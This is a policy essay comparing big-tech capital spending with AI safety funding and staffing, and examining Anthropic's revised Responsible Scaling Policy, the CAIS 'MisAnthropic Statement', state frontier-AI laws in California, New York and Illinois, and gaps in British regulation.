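The largest technology companies are spending far more on computing than anyone spends on safety research. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. By November the expected total was still above $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's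 *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) gives a total of $828 billion for five companies. These totals are fairly dependable because they come from the companies' own plans, but they include data centres that serve ordinary customers and do nothing to advance the most capable models.

Estimates of safety funding are much rougher. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of philanthropic funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure is the $1 billion expected from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. If it gave only as much as in 2025, the 2026 total would be about $1.2 billion. The bulletin's compiler warns that many entries are best guesses and that some grants appear twice.

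Taken at face value, these figures mean the four companies will spend about $400 on buildings and equipment for every philanthropic dollar that goes to safety, compared with about $740 in 2025. Microsoft alone attributes $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, about 14 times the philanthropic total. But this compares capital spending with research spending, and it leaves out what governments and the developers themselves spend on safety. A fair comparison would be between safety research and capability research inside the same companies, but outsiders cannot make it from these figures.

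The number of people working on AI safety is also uncertain. An estimated 1,100 or so worked full time at organisations focused on it in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The total in 2022 was about 400. The 2025 estimate relies on guesses about how many staff at each organisation work on safety. It misses many people at universities and in China, and probably counts too many at institutes with broader interests. The true number could easily be twice as high, but that would still be small for a technology that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

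Publication counts are more encouraging. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A similar count for 2026 at two of the largest conferences reached 8.3%. These shares depend heavily on how safety is defined and which papers it is compared with. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broader category that includes reliability, and counted 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* compared safety research with all AI research up to 2023 and found that it was a very small share.

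*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that corporate papers concentrate on alignment and testing and give little attention to risks that appear after deployment. This fits companies' incentives, because an aligned model is also a better product, while the benefits of studying harm after a sale go mainly to other people. Silva finds a related imbalance across the whole field. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of AI ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Safety research can therefore grow without giving some people any more assurance than before.

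### Paying for research that nobody can sell

Governments and donors can fund assurance that no single company would pay for. AISI's Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work on safeguards, control and related problems. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million and gives researchers computing power as well as money. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors. That is less than the four technology companies will spend in an average half-hour of 2026. The fund had by then made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

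Philanthropic funders cover a wider range. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants restrictions on AI such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, while Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academic research. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to this field in 2025, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises with the value of a company its grantees may need to criticise. Researchers who depend on a few donors also risk losing funding if a donor loses interest.

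In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to agree on what such money should fund. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It also discusses where rivals can cooperate without giving up an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. The report does not commit anyone to spend money, but it shows that scientists from rival countries want much of the same research.

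In the example of the two developers, research could end the race by making assurance faster, but not by only making it cheaper. Even if waiting cost nothing, a developer would still gain 1 by shipping early. If validation took six weeks instead of six months, the head start might be worth only 1 instead of 4, and both developers would do better by waiting. Funders therefore have a reason to prefer work that shortens validation, even when a slower method would be slightly more thorough.

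### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The best-documented case of a developer reconsidering an expensive promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. The first version, in September 2023, consisted of rules that required stronger safeguards once a model reached a stated capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these rules implied a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause.

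Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. One was that tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Finally, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

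Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The commitments it kept closely fit these incentives. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it built "at reasonable costs". Protection against theft by foreign governments, which would cost far more, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

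In place of the pause, Anthropic promised risk reports every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. By July, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the earlier policy let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also say that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke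 its word, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety commitments. That loss of trust makes coordination harder, because a promise to wait is useful only if rivals believe it.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to accept most of it. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. A strict trigger also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they note that Anthropic still largely grades itself. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The law that Amodei outlined in November is a partial step towards this.

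On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement of the statement also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The share sale still raised over $81 billion, the most any company has raised in its first sale of shares.

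The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate for future safeguards, though Williams and Freund find that it did not lower any protection already in place. The word "quietly" is partly fair, since the company explained its reasoning at length in February but did not mention a pause in its announcement. The signatories range from Nate Soares, MIRI's president, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement shows wide distrust of the company's image, but little about what anyone should do instead. In the two-developer example, a sincere company could warn about a danger while racing towards it, though the signatories see a contradiction in doing so.

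### What the law requires

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. The details below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for California and New York, and from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
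|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund note. These duties make it harder for a company to change its promises unnoticed or hide an accident, but none of them makes a developer wait for evidence of safety before a release. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That may be enough to make a company file a report, but the developer in the example gains 2,000 times as much by shipping early. The Illinois audits could have more influence, especially if courts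 and insurers use their findings. However, a developer may release several models between annual audits.

Britain has no comparable law for the most capable models. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The government has no power to require access to a model, or to restrict or halt a deployment. The law does not require independent verification of developers' safety claims, proof of safety before a release, or incident reports. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are insufficient, as are safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. People who are harmed lack adequate means of redress, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

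AISI cannot fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that the institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Both statements can be true, but how closely the two cooperate would matter less if AISI had a legal right of access.

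The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would do most to change the two developers' choice, if courts could enforce it against companies based abroad.

### Acting before there is proof

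Lawmakers who want to require assurance face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Suppose a new capability may cause $200 billion of damage next year unless lawmakers require a safeguard that costs $5 billion. If the chance of the damage is 10%, waiting a year for proof has an expected cost of

0.1 × $200 billion = $20 billion,

which is four times the cost of acting. If the chance is 1%, waiting costs $2 billion and acting early is the mistake. The two options are equal at 2.5%. Lawmakers seldom know the chance that precisely, and the clearest evidence may be the damage itself.

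Waiting makes most sense when better evidence will arrive soon and any early harm will be small. The first condition failed in Anthropic's biology trial, where the evidence came too late for the models that mattered. If-then rules were meant to avoid this dilemma by settling the response before the danger appeared, but they need a test that can detect when the "if" condition has been met.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence. Requiring incident reports and access for testers does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and reveals the danger sooner if it is large. Lawmakers can also write a law to expire unless they renew it, which limits the damage from a mistake. The committee's call for proof of safety before release would go further, since developers would have to supply the evidence instead of the government having to prove harm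 first.

### The case against heavy requirements

Opponents of strict rules argue that they would delay large benefits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in British labour productivity, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. It replies that people will not use AI widely unless they trust it, so rules that earn trust will speed up adoption. It also hopes that Britain can export assurance services. The argument about trust is plausible for hospitals and banks, which answer to their own regulators. It is weaker for consumer products, since people use many services they distrust.

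Another objection is that only large companies can afford to comply, so the rules would protect the leading developers from competition. The MisAnthropic Statement makes a version of this charge when it accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". New York addresses the objection by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though a smaller company could still publish a dangerous model.

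National rules also bind only some of the competing developers. If a law made A wait but left B free to ship, A would get 2 and B would get 11, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears. A government can demand the same evidence from every company that sells in its market, wherever it is based, but it cannot easily control a model that anyone can download. The committee accepts that most advanced models come from the United States and China, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention during its 2027 G20 presidency.

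The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to measure what the rules would demand. A legal limit on catastrophic risk would require companies to give a number that the available tests cannot support, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds is good evidence of this. The objection is a reason not to write particular tests and limits into law now, but it has little force against reporting, access and independent audits, which would help supply the missing measurements. If outsiders run the tests, a company also has less opportunity to avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold.

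### Conduct that would show a change

Developers have made many statements in favour of caution, so the useful evidence is whether they accept a disadvantage to act on it. A strong example would be a developer holding back a finished model because an outside assessor found the evidence inadequate, while a rival was already selling a similar one. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a modest step in this direction, but Anthropic chose the length itself and did not tie it to any standard of evidence.

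Spending would be another sign. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, and require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A developer could also accept liability in its contracts with hospitals instead of passing it on. If insurers began charging less for systems with better audits, companies that paid for assurance would start to earn money from it.

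Governments can show the same willingness through what they buy. A health service that turned down a cheaper and more capable system because the developer could not support its safety claims would give every other supplier a reason to support their own. Regulators' willingness to wait will be tested when an auditor objects to a release worth billions of dollars and the developer's rivals are about to ship.
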